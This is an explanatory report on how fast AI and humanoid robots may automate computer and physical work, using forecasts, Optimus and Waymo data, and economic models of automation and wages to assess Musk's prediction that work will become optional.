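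The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the rest to happen very quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, which is within Musk's window of 12 to 18 months.

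Their argument rests on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. They then extended several recent trends, most of which lead to the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

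Those methods share a good deal of evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the report was heavily redacted, so it is hard for outsiders to check. Companies that do AI research also build their tools around it, so an AI that is excellent at that research might still need time to learn how a hospital's billing department works.

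Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is far more cautious in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He looks at how long a task AI agents can complete with 80% success, and compares forecasts with results inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply actual task lengths of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's latest measurements reach 27 hours only at 50% success.

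Naam also argues that reliability has improved much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The curve through OpenAI's success rates supports his argument. Between March and October, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose only from roughly 13 minutes to 17, which means agents have become much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

The 80% horizon, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, may be low because some of the tasks are flawed. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers give agents are impossible or badly described, even a highly capable agent can't succeed at more than 80% of them, and the horizon will stay near zero. Naam discusses this objection. To settle it, researchers would need a record of how often skilled people fail at the same tasks.

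If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a month-long task in spring 2029, about 20 months after METR's trend does. Ho forecast that AI would be able to do his tasks by the end of the decade. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. On this evidence, Musk's timeline of 12 to 18 months is possible for a large share of well-defined digital tasks but too early for dependable work across most office jobs. Even the cautious dates come well before 2035, the earliest year in the range he gave in Washington for work becoming optional. If AI takes over computer work a few years later than he predicts, that would not by itself make his forecast about optional work wrong.

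## Whether robots can take over physical work

Musk's prediction depends mainly on robots, and they are further from doing a whole job than AI is from doing one at a computer.

Factories already use more than four million industrial robots. Most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat one movement on parts that arrive in the same position every time. Giving such an arm a new job can mean rebuilding everything around it. A humanoid robot should avoid that expense because it can use the stairs, doors and tools that people use. The same machine could unload a lorry and then clean toilets.

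### What a robot has to be able to do

A waiter can clear tables in a café while thinking about something else. A robot doing the same work has to find a glass among the plates, even if the glass is half hidden behind a menu, and grip it firmly without breaking it. It then has to carry the glass to the kitchen without walking into a child who runs out from under a table. If it drops the glass, it has to detect that, keep people away from the pieces and sweep them up.

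Demonstrations rarely show how well a robot recovers from mistakes. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports Musk's own complaint that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in the real world. Small error rates add up. If the café robot handles 1,000 items in a shift and mishandles 1% of them, it has ten accidents. If each takes six minutes to clean up, a person spends an hour a day on them and has to stay nearby for the whole shift. At 0.1%, the robot has one accident a day, but someone still has to be nearby unless it can fix its own mistakes.

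A walking robot is harder to make safe than a robotic arm. An arm usually works behind a fence and stops when someone cuts the power, but a 60-kilogram humanoid falls over and could land on someone nearby.

### How robots learn

Developers often begin training a robot with demonstrations. A person wearing a headset and gloves steers the robot's arms through a task while a computer records the camera images and every movement. A model then learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. But recording each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time, and the robot tends to fail when something happens that nobody demonstrated.

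Simulation is much cheaper. Thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, faster than real time, with a reward whenever they succeed. This works well for walking, because a computer can accurately model a stiff leg on a hard floor. Wet sponges and tangled cables are much harder to model, so a robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulator.

Many developers now use both kinds of data to train a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into motor commands several times a second. They usually start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, so the robot can recognise a cup it has never handled, but the internet has very little data on how hard to grip it.

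In July 2026 Tesla said that Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn work by watching instead of being programmed (PYMNTS, *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching*, 2026). Three months later Musk described a slower plan, to have 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this plan to a lack of training data. Tesla's cars send back data from millions of journeys, but the company has no comparable fleet of robots.

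One large advantage robots have over toddlers is that developers can copy what one robot learns to all the others. Together, 20,000 robots practising for 20 hours a day would get as much practice each day as a person gets in about 220 years of full-time work. It is uncertain how much they would learn, because a robot can fail at the same thing thousands of times without improving.

### Optimus at the end of 2026

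Tesla does not publish how many Optimus robots it builds, and its third-quarter results also omitted orders and revenue for Optimus (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The best estimate comes from the technology news site The Information, which reported that Tesla went from building a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. It also reported that managers wanted a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year (summarised in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). At 300 a week, building enough robots for the academy would take eight to 15 months.

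Tesla keeps most of its Optimus robots in-house for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on specific programmed tasks. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of what the robots did for guests. A programmed robot doesn't need an operator for each movement, but someone still has to set up each task, as with industrial arms. In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed would come within a month or two.

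Tesla has missed some of its dates and met others. Musk had predicted 5,000 robots in 2025, a number Tesla probably didn't reach, according to techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. In October 2025 he planned a production line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 (Tesla North, *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). A year later most of that line was in place, but he said that reaching the full rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Tesla kept a more modest promise from its second-quarter update, to start production at its Fremont, California, factory later in the year.

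At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla plans to begin delivering robots to other companies at about the same time, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Musk also suggested the robots could be in homes in about a year, but that Tesla has not announced a price or opened orders.

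The hand is the main hardware problem. Robot fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they don't heal as skin does. The custom gears are also not yet reliable. Lambert reported in October that Tesla still has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month.

How long a robot lasts matters more to an employer than its purchase price. Musk has talked of selling Optimus for $20,000 to $30,000. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that the cost of building it is approaching the expected cost of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that sells for $29,990. A $30,000 robot that works 126 hours a week for three years costs about $1.50 an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. If it wears out after a month, it costs about $55 an hour, and most employers would do better to hire a person.

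### Chinese makers and where their robots go

Chinese companies sell almost all the humanoids that customers can buy. Two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, have about three-quarters of the world market, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

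Other counts for the first half range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The higher figure comes from a Chinese industry alliance. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) and TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) both use IDC's data but give different Chinese shares. The 95% is probably the share made by Chinese companies, and the 77.9% the share that went to buyers in China.

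These figures are weak evidence of how much human work the robots replace, because a robot that greets visitors counts the same as one that unloads lorries. DIGITIMES reports that most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places. Yu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* that industrial use is also growing.

Musk says nobody is close to Tesla. Lambert disagrees. He considers the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's robot company, Boston Dynamics, at least as far along, although they have the same trouble with hands, durability and AI. If several companies are about equally close, Musk's prediction doesn't depend on Tesla succeeding, but having more companies may not help much if they are all stuck on the same problems.

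### A billion robots in ten years

Musk expects a billion humanoid robots within a decade. Judging by Counterpoint's figures, with an allowance for robots sold before 2026, the world now has roughly 50,000. Reaching a billion would take 14.3 doublings, or one every 8.4 months for ten years. The doubling time depends little on the starting figure. It would be about seven months from 10,000 robots and nine months from 100,000.

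Shipments have recently been growing fast enough to meet Musk's prediction. IDC's 432% annual increase means they double about every five months, and Counterpoint's increase of close to 300% means they double about every six. But growth may already be slowing. Comparing Counterpoint's third quarter with the average quarter in the first half gives a doubling time of a little over eight months, almost exactly the pace the prediction requires. One quarter is a short period, but the industry would have to keep up that pace until 2036, and doubling would be much harder at 500 million robots than at 50,000.

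| If the number of robots doubles every | The world has a billion in |
|---|---|
| 8.4 months | Late 2036 |
| 12 months | Early 2041 |
| 18 months | 2048 |
| 24 months | 2055 |

On Musk's schedule, companies would make about 630 million robots in the final year, roughly seven times the 90 million or so motor vehicles the world now makes annually. Tesla plans a factory in Texas that would eventually make 10 million robots a year. It would take about 63 factories of that size to make 630 million.

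Cars took more than a century to reach a billion, counting from Ford's Model T in 1908 to about 2010, while smartphones took about 16 years, from the first models in the mid-1990s to 2012. The smartphone example is more encouraging for Musk, but phone makers could use an electronics industry that already made hundreds of millions of ordinary phones a year, and buyers already knew what a phone was for.

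A humanoid is much lighter than a car. At 60 kilograms each, 630 million robots would weigh about 38 million tonnes, a little over a quarter of the weight of the cars made in a year. Making the parts is the harder problem. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk told investors that "there is no supply chain" for it, according to a transcript from AllMind. Carmakers can buy wheels and windscreens from established suppliers, but for Optimus, Tesla has to make many of the parts itself or persuade other companies to start making them.

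A single rich country could make work optional with far fewer than a billion robots. If 80 million Americans do mainly physical work and each robot can replace three of them, the United States would need about 27 million robots. Today's world total would have to double nine times to reach that number. Musk's figure of a billion robots could be ten times too high and work could still become optional in America, provided that the robots could do the jobs and people had an income without working.

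### Five times a person's output

Musk has also said that one robot will produce five times as much as a person because it can work around the clock. The calculation is simple:

robot's output ÷ person's output = (robot's hours × robot's speed) ÷ person's hours

A robot that works as fast as a person has a speed of 1 here. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so a robot that works at the same speed and never stops produces 168 ÷ 40, or 4.2 times as much. The ratio is higher over a whole year because people take holidays. If a person works 1,800 hours a year, the ratio is almost 4.9, so Musk's figure is close to the maximum for a machine that never stops.

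Real robots stop for charging and repairs. If that takes a quarter of the week, a robot works for 126 hours and, at a person's speed, produces about 3.2 times as much as a person. At half that speed, it produces about 1.6 times as much. To produce five times as much as a person with that much downtime, it would have to work about 60% faster than a person. That could be possible, since some industrial arms are already much faster than people at the one movement they make, and a robot that stays in one place could run from a cable and avoid charging.

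Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts and run for about 1,250 hours during an eleven-month trial at a BMW factory in South Carolina. A full-time worker would have put in about 1,650 hours over the same period, and a machine that never stopped would have run for 8,000. The trial was meant to test the robot and is now a year old, so newer models may run for longer.

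Many jobs don't need to be done at night. A café that opens for 70 hours a week can use a robot waiter for at most 70 hours, which is 1.75 times a full-time employee's 40-hour week. The robot could clean offices at night, but somebody would have to move it there, and it would have to be good at both jobs.

This ratio also affects Musk's claim that a billion robots would outproduce humanity. A billion robots would supply more labour than the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers if each did the work of 4.2 people, and slightly less if each did the work of 3.2. Either amount would transform the economy, so whether robots can do the work at all matters much more than whether they reach the fivefold target.

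### What driverless taxis suggest about the pace

Driverless taxis are the most advanced machines that do physical work among the public without an attendant. Their job is easier than a humanoid robot's in one way, because a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them. But a car's mistakes are more dangerous because it is faster and heavier.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator of driverless taxis. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

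Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides are the work of about 6,250 drivers. So after 17 years, one of the best-funded efforts to automate a physical job does as much work as the drivers in one large city. The next 17 years should look very different, because Waymo is growing quickly and most of the first 17 went into making the technology safe enough to use. But its history is a reason not to assume that a robot will be common soon after it first works.

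Tesla is growing faster from a smaller base. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres) without a driver by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). By early December, Tesla put the total at 10 million miles, with service in eight cities. Sina's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) cites a Tesla safety report that lists no injuries between 22 January and 18 October. Most of the 10 million miles probably came after that period, so the report is weak evidence of the larger fleet's safety. The cars also still need some human help, as Musk said in December that Tesla staff remotely move cars that get stuck.

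Waymo has faced new restrictions despite a good safety record. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix yet, according to the motoring site Carscoops. 苏 reports that the US road safety agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that its Cybercab meets federal standards.

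Driverless cars share the same software, so a fault in one may be a fault in all of them. A regulator therefore has good reason to restrict the whole fleet, whereas the police can deal individually with a taxi driver who ignores a road closure. Humanoid robots would pose the same problem. A hospital that used them for all its cleaning and laundry would need either people who could step in when a recall stopped every robot on the same day or a second make of robot with different software.

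### Whether robots could speed up the making of robots

The economist Ioana Marinescu has several reasons for doubting Musk's dates, including the cost of robots, their specialisation and their slow adoption. Cost looks like the weakest reason if Tesla can sell a durable robot for about $30,000. Her point about specialisation still holds, since even a human-shaped robot is specialised if somebody has to program each task. Driverless taxis support her point about slow adoption, though regulators and the work of mapping new cities contribute to the delay as well as customers.

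The best reply to her is that past progress may be a poor guide, because people designed and built all the earlier robots. AI could help engineers design better hands and gears, and write their control software. Robots could then work in robot factories, with each generation helping to build a larger number of new robots. If that happened, growth could speed up just when experience with cars suggests it should slow down.

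Labour would not limit this process for long. Suppose that making a robot and all its parts takes 500 hours of human work. A robot working 126 hours a week could do that much work in four weeks at a person's speed, or eight weeks at half that speed. Both are much shorter than the 8.4 months Musk allows for each doubling.

However, a robot factory needs machine tools, buildings and chips as well as labour. Musk says that today's suppliers can't make enough chips for Optimus at the scale he wants, and Tesla doesn't expect its own planned chip factory, Terafab, to reach volume production until late 2028. As 易 notes, the part in shortest supply limits the output of the whole line. If AI makes 9,999 of the parts ten times easier to produce but the last one stays as hard as before, Tesla still can't build any more robots.

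Some tests also take time, however clever the designer is. Engineers can find out sooner whether a robot hand will last a year by running hundreds of hands at once and working them harder than normal. But they may still miss a fault that appears only after months of ordinary use, and by then the factory may have made another 100,000 hands.

The two parts of the reply would also start at different times. AI can help with design now, but robots can't do much to build other robots until they can handle varied factory work, which Optimus can't do yet. Suppose they learn to do it in 2030, about two years after Musk's current target for a useful robot, and the world then has a million of them. To reach a billion by 2036, the number would have to double about every seven months, which is faster than the humanoid industry seems to be growing now. To reach a billion by 2045, the end of the range Musk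 gave for optional work, it would have to double every 18 months.

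## What automation does to wages and the demand for people

People could still be needed even if robots can do physical work. The effect on wages depends on how much work remains that only people can do, and pay could rise a great deal before it fell.

### How machines displace people and create work

Economists often study automation with a *task model*, in which an employer uses a person or a machine for each task, whichever costs less. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and delivery. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three effects of new technology on the total employers pay for labour.

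When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the *displacement effect*). But production also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of the product or spend their savings elsewhere, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the *productivity effect*). Technology can also create new tasks for people, as computers did for programmers (the *reinstatement effect*).

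Displacement always lowers the labour share, the part of income paid to workers, but total pay can still rise if output grows enough. Suppose an industry produces $100 million a year and pays $60 million of it in wages, and automation then cuts the labour share to 50%. Wages rise to $65 million if output grows to $130 million, but fall to $52.5 million if output grows only to $105 million. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people without saving much money. A cheap, excellent robot would be better for the remaining workers, as long as there were still tasks for them to do.

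Musk's example of buildings full of people who calculated interest fits the model well. Electronic computers displaced them and made calculation so cheap that businesses did far more of it. Computers also created work in programming, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

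The new work has not always kept up with the losses. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced US demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.7% a year while reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital can't explain. Anything else that moved those shares, such as workers losing bargaining power, would distort the estimates.

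*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. Groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation saw their wages fall by 12% relative to other groups. Groups with an extra 10% in new tasks had a relative wage rise of 8.5%. These comparisons can't establish whether automation raised or lowered wages overall, because its effect on everyone's productivity cancels out in comparisons between groups.

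### Whether Musk assumes a fixed amount of work

The *lump-of-labour fallacy* is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar criticism of people who expect AI to reduce employment. According to Fortune (2023), he argued that they assume companies have no new ideas, and that most companies would use the money they save to expand and hire.

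Musk's prediction about jobs doesn't depend on the fallacy, although his prediction at Davos that people would run out of things to ask robots for comes closer to it. People could want an unlimited number of new things and still employ nobody to make them if machines did the new work better and more cheaply. Musk often points out that jobs have always changed, and in eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs*, he says the difference now is the speed and scale of the change.

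The main disagreement is about whether people will be better than machines at the new tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task people can do. Its example of a new job is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for an AI model. A prompt engineer decides what result is wanted, drafts the instructions, reads the output and judges whether to try again. People could do all these things long before the job existed. A machine that could also do them all could take the job as soon as it existed.

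That argument holds only if a machine that can do each part of a job can also combine the parts. Today's AI is noticeably worse at whole jobs than at separate tasks, so combining tasks seems to be a separate skill, though one that AI could learn.

### When machines do nine tasks out of ten

Suppose making a chair takes ten one-hour tasks, so one worker makes four chairs in a 40-hour week. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at negligible cost. Every chair still needs the tenth, so the workers move to it, and each now completes 40 chairs a week.

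The tenth task is a *bottleneck task*, meaning that machines can't do it and the product can't be made without it. Each extra worker used to add four chairs a week and now adds 40, so competing employers will bid up the wage. If machines cost almost nothing, a worker's pay can rise enough to buy ten times as many chairs as before.

If every industry changed in the same way, people could buy ten times as much of everything, or earn their old income by working four hours a week. Work would be close to optional even though employers would still need people, a combination that Musk ruled out at Davos.

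The example depends on some optimistic assumptions. If only chairs become cheaper and customers want three times as many, the industry needs three-tenths of its workers, and the rest have to find other jobs. If the tenth task is fine carving that few people can learn, those few become rich while everyone else competes for other work. Korinek and Suh similarly find that when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group earns more and more while the pay of the rest collapses.

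There also have to be enough machines. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, one unit of capital does as much work as one unit of labour at any task that machines can do. People earn more than machines only if

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. At 90%, the right-hand side is 9, so the machines must be able to do more than nine times as much work as the whole workforce. With fewer machines than that, some people have to keep doing tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

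### When a robot can do the whole job

Now suppose a robot can also do the tenth task. It costs $30,000 and lasts five years, working 5,000 hours a year. Over those 25,000 hours, the purchase price comes to $1.20 an hour. If electricity, repairs and other running costs add $1 an hour, the robot costs $2.20 an hour in total.

If the robot replaces a person hour for hour, no employer needs to pay a person more than $2.20 an hour, or $4,400 for a year of 2,000 hours. The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, the limit would be $4.40 an hour, and if it worked at full speed but wore out after one year, the limit would be $7.

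Wages would fall to this level gradually. While robots were scarce, their owners could rent them out for nearly as much as a person costs, perhaps $20 an hour where people earn $22, and employers who couldn't get one would go on hiring people. As factories made more robots, the rent would fall towards $2.20 and wages would follow. A slow increase in the number of robots would therefore give workers time to adjust, even if the robots were already as capable as people.

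A wage of $2.20 would also buy more than it does today, because robots would make many things cheaper. If a good's only cost is labour that used to cost $22 an hour, its price falls by 90%, as much as the wage, so a worker can buy as much of it as before.

But prices also include the cost of land, energy and materials. A household might earn $44,000 and spend $11,000 on the land under its home, as part of the rent, and $33,000 on everything else. If its income and the cost of everything else both fall by 90%, it earns $4,400, spends $3,300 and has $1,100 left for land that still costs $11,000. For the household to live as well as before, land would have to become 90% cheaper too. Land could instead become more expensive, because the owners of the robots would have more money to spend on it and would need sites for their factories.

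In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo makes a more optimistic argument about total wages. He imagines sending some workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they did before. If their total pay outside the zone were less than the value of what they could produce inside it, the economy would gain by moving them there. In efficient markets, no such gain remains, so people as a group must earn at least as much as they did before AI.

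This holds only if nothing besides human skill and computing power is scarce. A zone without AI would also need farmland and energy, and it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo admits the problem but thinks it is limited, partly because AI could increase the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that people own land as well as their labour. That helps a farmer who owns land much more than it helps a tenant. Even where total wages rise, some people's wages can fall.

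### What the growth models find

Restrepo's main result generalizes the example of the $2.20 robot, with computing power, or *compute*, in place of the robot. Compute here includes the energy and machinery that AI needs for physical work. He assumes that AI will be able to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute and that the amount available will grow without limit. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call his predictions striking and stress that they concern a world with both AGI and abundant compute.

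He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. A person's wage then settles at or below the value of the compute needed to replace them. Output grows with compute but wages don't, so the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero. If the world's computers could do 99 times as much work as all its people, wages would make up at most 1% of income.

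Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21. By those estimates, the computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, so it is now too low, and many jobs may need much less computation than a whole brain performs. Still, the estimates are a reason to think that a shortage of compute could protect wages for some time after AI learned to do people's jobs.

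Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a reason why much of today's work might never be important enough to automate. But pay for that work would still be limited, because if wages rose above the cost of the compute that could replace the workers, employers would have a reason to automate it.

Korinek and Suh simulate what happens on the way to full automation. Their scenarios all start with about 61% of tasks automated and two-thirds of income going to labour, but each assumes a different speed of automation.

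| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Fall by 1% a year but never reach zero | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in five years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
| Sudden burst of automation | Many disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

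Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. If AI learns a large share of tasks in a few years, investment may lag behind, leaving too few machines to do them all, and displaced workers crowd into the remaining work. In the last scenario, investment eventually catches up, workers become scarce again and wages rise.

These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both full-automation scenarios, a figure that follows directly from the values Korinek and Suh chose for productivity, saving and the wear on machines. The results also change sharply with the assumptions about scarce resources. When minerals or some other fixed resource account for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. When AI also automates research, technology can improve fast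 enough to make wages rise rapidly. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects, so their paper does not show which would be stronger.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, are more sceptical about fast growth because they treat tasks as *weak links*. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal, however well the rest of it was built. In the same way, an economy with unlimited software still needs somebody to rewire buildings. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share *s* of the economy:

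new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, as in the chair example, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2%. Cognitive work earns about a third of the economy's income, and automating all of it would raise output by only 18%. But that gain depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5, automating cognitive work would raise output by 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

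The calculation also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose cognitive workers are half the workforce, and that they all move into physical jobs and do them as well as the people already there. With σ still at 0.3, output rises by about 48% instead of 18%. But wages fall by about 63%, because twice as many people are doing physical work with the same buildings and machines. The stock of buildings and machines has to grow by about half before wages return to their old level. If it doubles, wages end up nearly 80% higher than at the start.

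AI will probably be able to do computer work some years before robots can do physical work. Former accountants might then compete with electricians and care workers for jobs, though they would need time to retrain. Whether wages fell would depend on how fast companies built the equipment the newcomers needed.

Jones and Tonetti find that the long-run effect on workers depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, machines become so plentiful that nearly all income goes to labour, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. Workers could therefore do very well in an economy with 95% of its tasks automated, but receive almost none of its income if the rest were automated too.

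Jones and Tonetti estimate the timing for two rates of automation. If automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can take over every task. Infinite income is physically impossible, so the model can't describe a real economy at that point. The paper is preliminary, and they estimated historical rates of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

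History gives them some support. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) repeats Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

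Critics accept much of this logic but expect the weak links to disappear sooner. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the assumption that automation will happen earlier than Jones expects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take bottlenecks. AI's recent progress supports the critics on computer work, where automation looks likely to outpace its past rate. It is much weaker evidence about physical work, where most of the remaining weak links would be.

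### Whether there is always something for people to do

Some economists reply that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a robot can make 20 loaves or ten shirts in an hour, and a person can make five loaves or one shirt. The robot is better at both. But it gives up two loaves for every shirt it makes, while the person gives up five, so the person should bake.

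The person will then have work, but for very little pay. A robot costing $2.20 an hour makes 20 loaves, so the labour in each loaf costs 11 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than that per loaf, so the person, who makes five loaves an hour, can earn only 55 cents. Making shirts would bring in only 22 cents an hour. The person's comparative advantage is in baking, which pays better than making shirts, but neither job pays enough to live on.

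Even the 55 cents is uncertain. If giving a person a safe place to work costs an employer 60 cents an hour more than housing a robot, the job isn't worth offering. A minimum wage above 55 cents would also rule out the job.

The reply is stronger while robots or compute are scarce. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare a superintelligent AI's dealings with people to a person's dealings with ants. The AI could have better things to do than simple work, so it might trade with people, just as a person might trade with ants that could clean the kitchen. If every robot had other work worth $100 an hour, a person's hour of baking would free a robot for that work and be worth far more than 55 cents.

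But if robots earned $100 an hour and cost $2.20 to build and run, companies would quickly build more. People could keep that higher wage only if something, such as a shortage of chips or energy, limited the number of robots. Restrepo similarly points out that trade theory doesn't require both sides to specialise, and that a very large trading partner can make both goods and set their prices. Once there are enough robots, they bake bread too, and the cost of their bread limits the baker's wage.

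### Work that people want from people

Some customers will want a person even when a machine is just as good. Jones notes in his slides that chess is more popular than ever, even though a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent years. People may value art, music and sport in the same way. Jones suggests this demand could keep labour's share of income high, because services that only people can provide would become expensive compared with machine-made goods.

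Chess suggests that people enjoy human contests, but it is weaker evidence that many people can earn a living from them. Most players are paid nothing, and one famous player can entertain millions of viewers. Teaching and care could support many more jobs, since a person can teach or care for only a few others at a time.

The earlier example of an island with 100 people shows how much such demand could matter. Its ten owners have robots that produce $100 million a year, and the 90 former workers have no wages. If the owners spend $10 million a year on human teachers, musicians and cooks, the 90 earn an average of about $111,000, far more than their old $60,000. If the owners spend only $1 million, the average is about $11,000. Very rich people could therefore replace the lost wages by spending a modest share of their income on human services, provided that most of the 90 could offer the services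 they wanted.

Korinek and Suh use the term *nostalgic jobs* for work that society reserves for people although machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep workers scarce and wages rising even when full automation is technically possible. A government could achieve something similar by slowing automation, but the country would give up a growing share of its potential output, eventually almost all of it.

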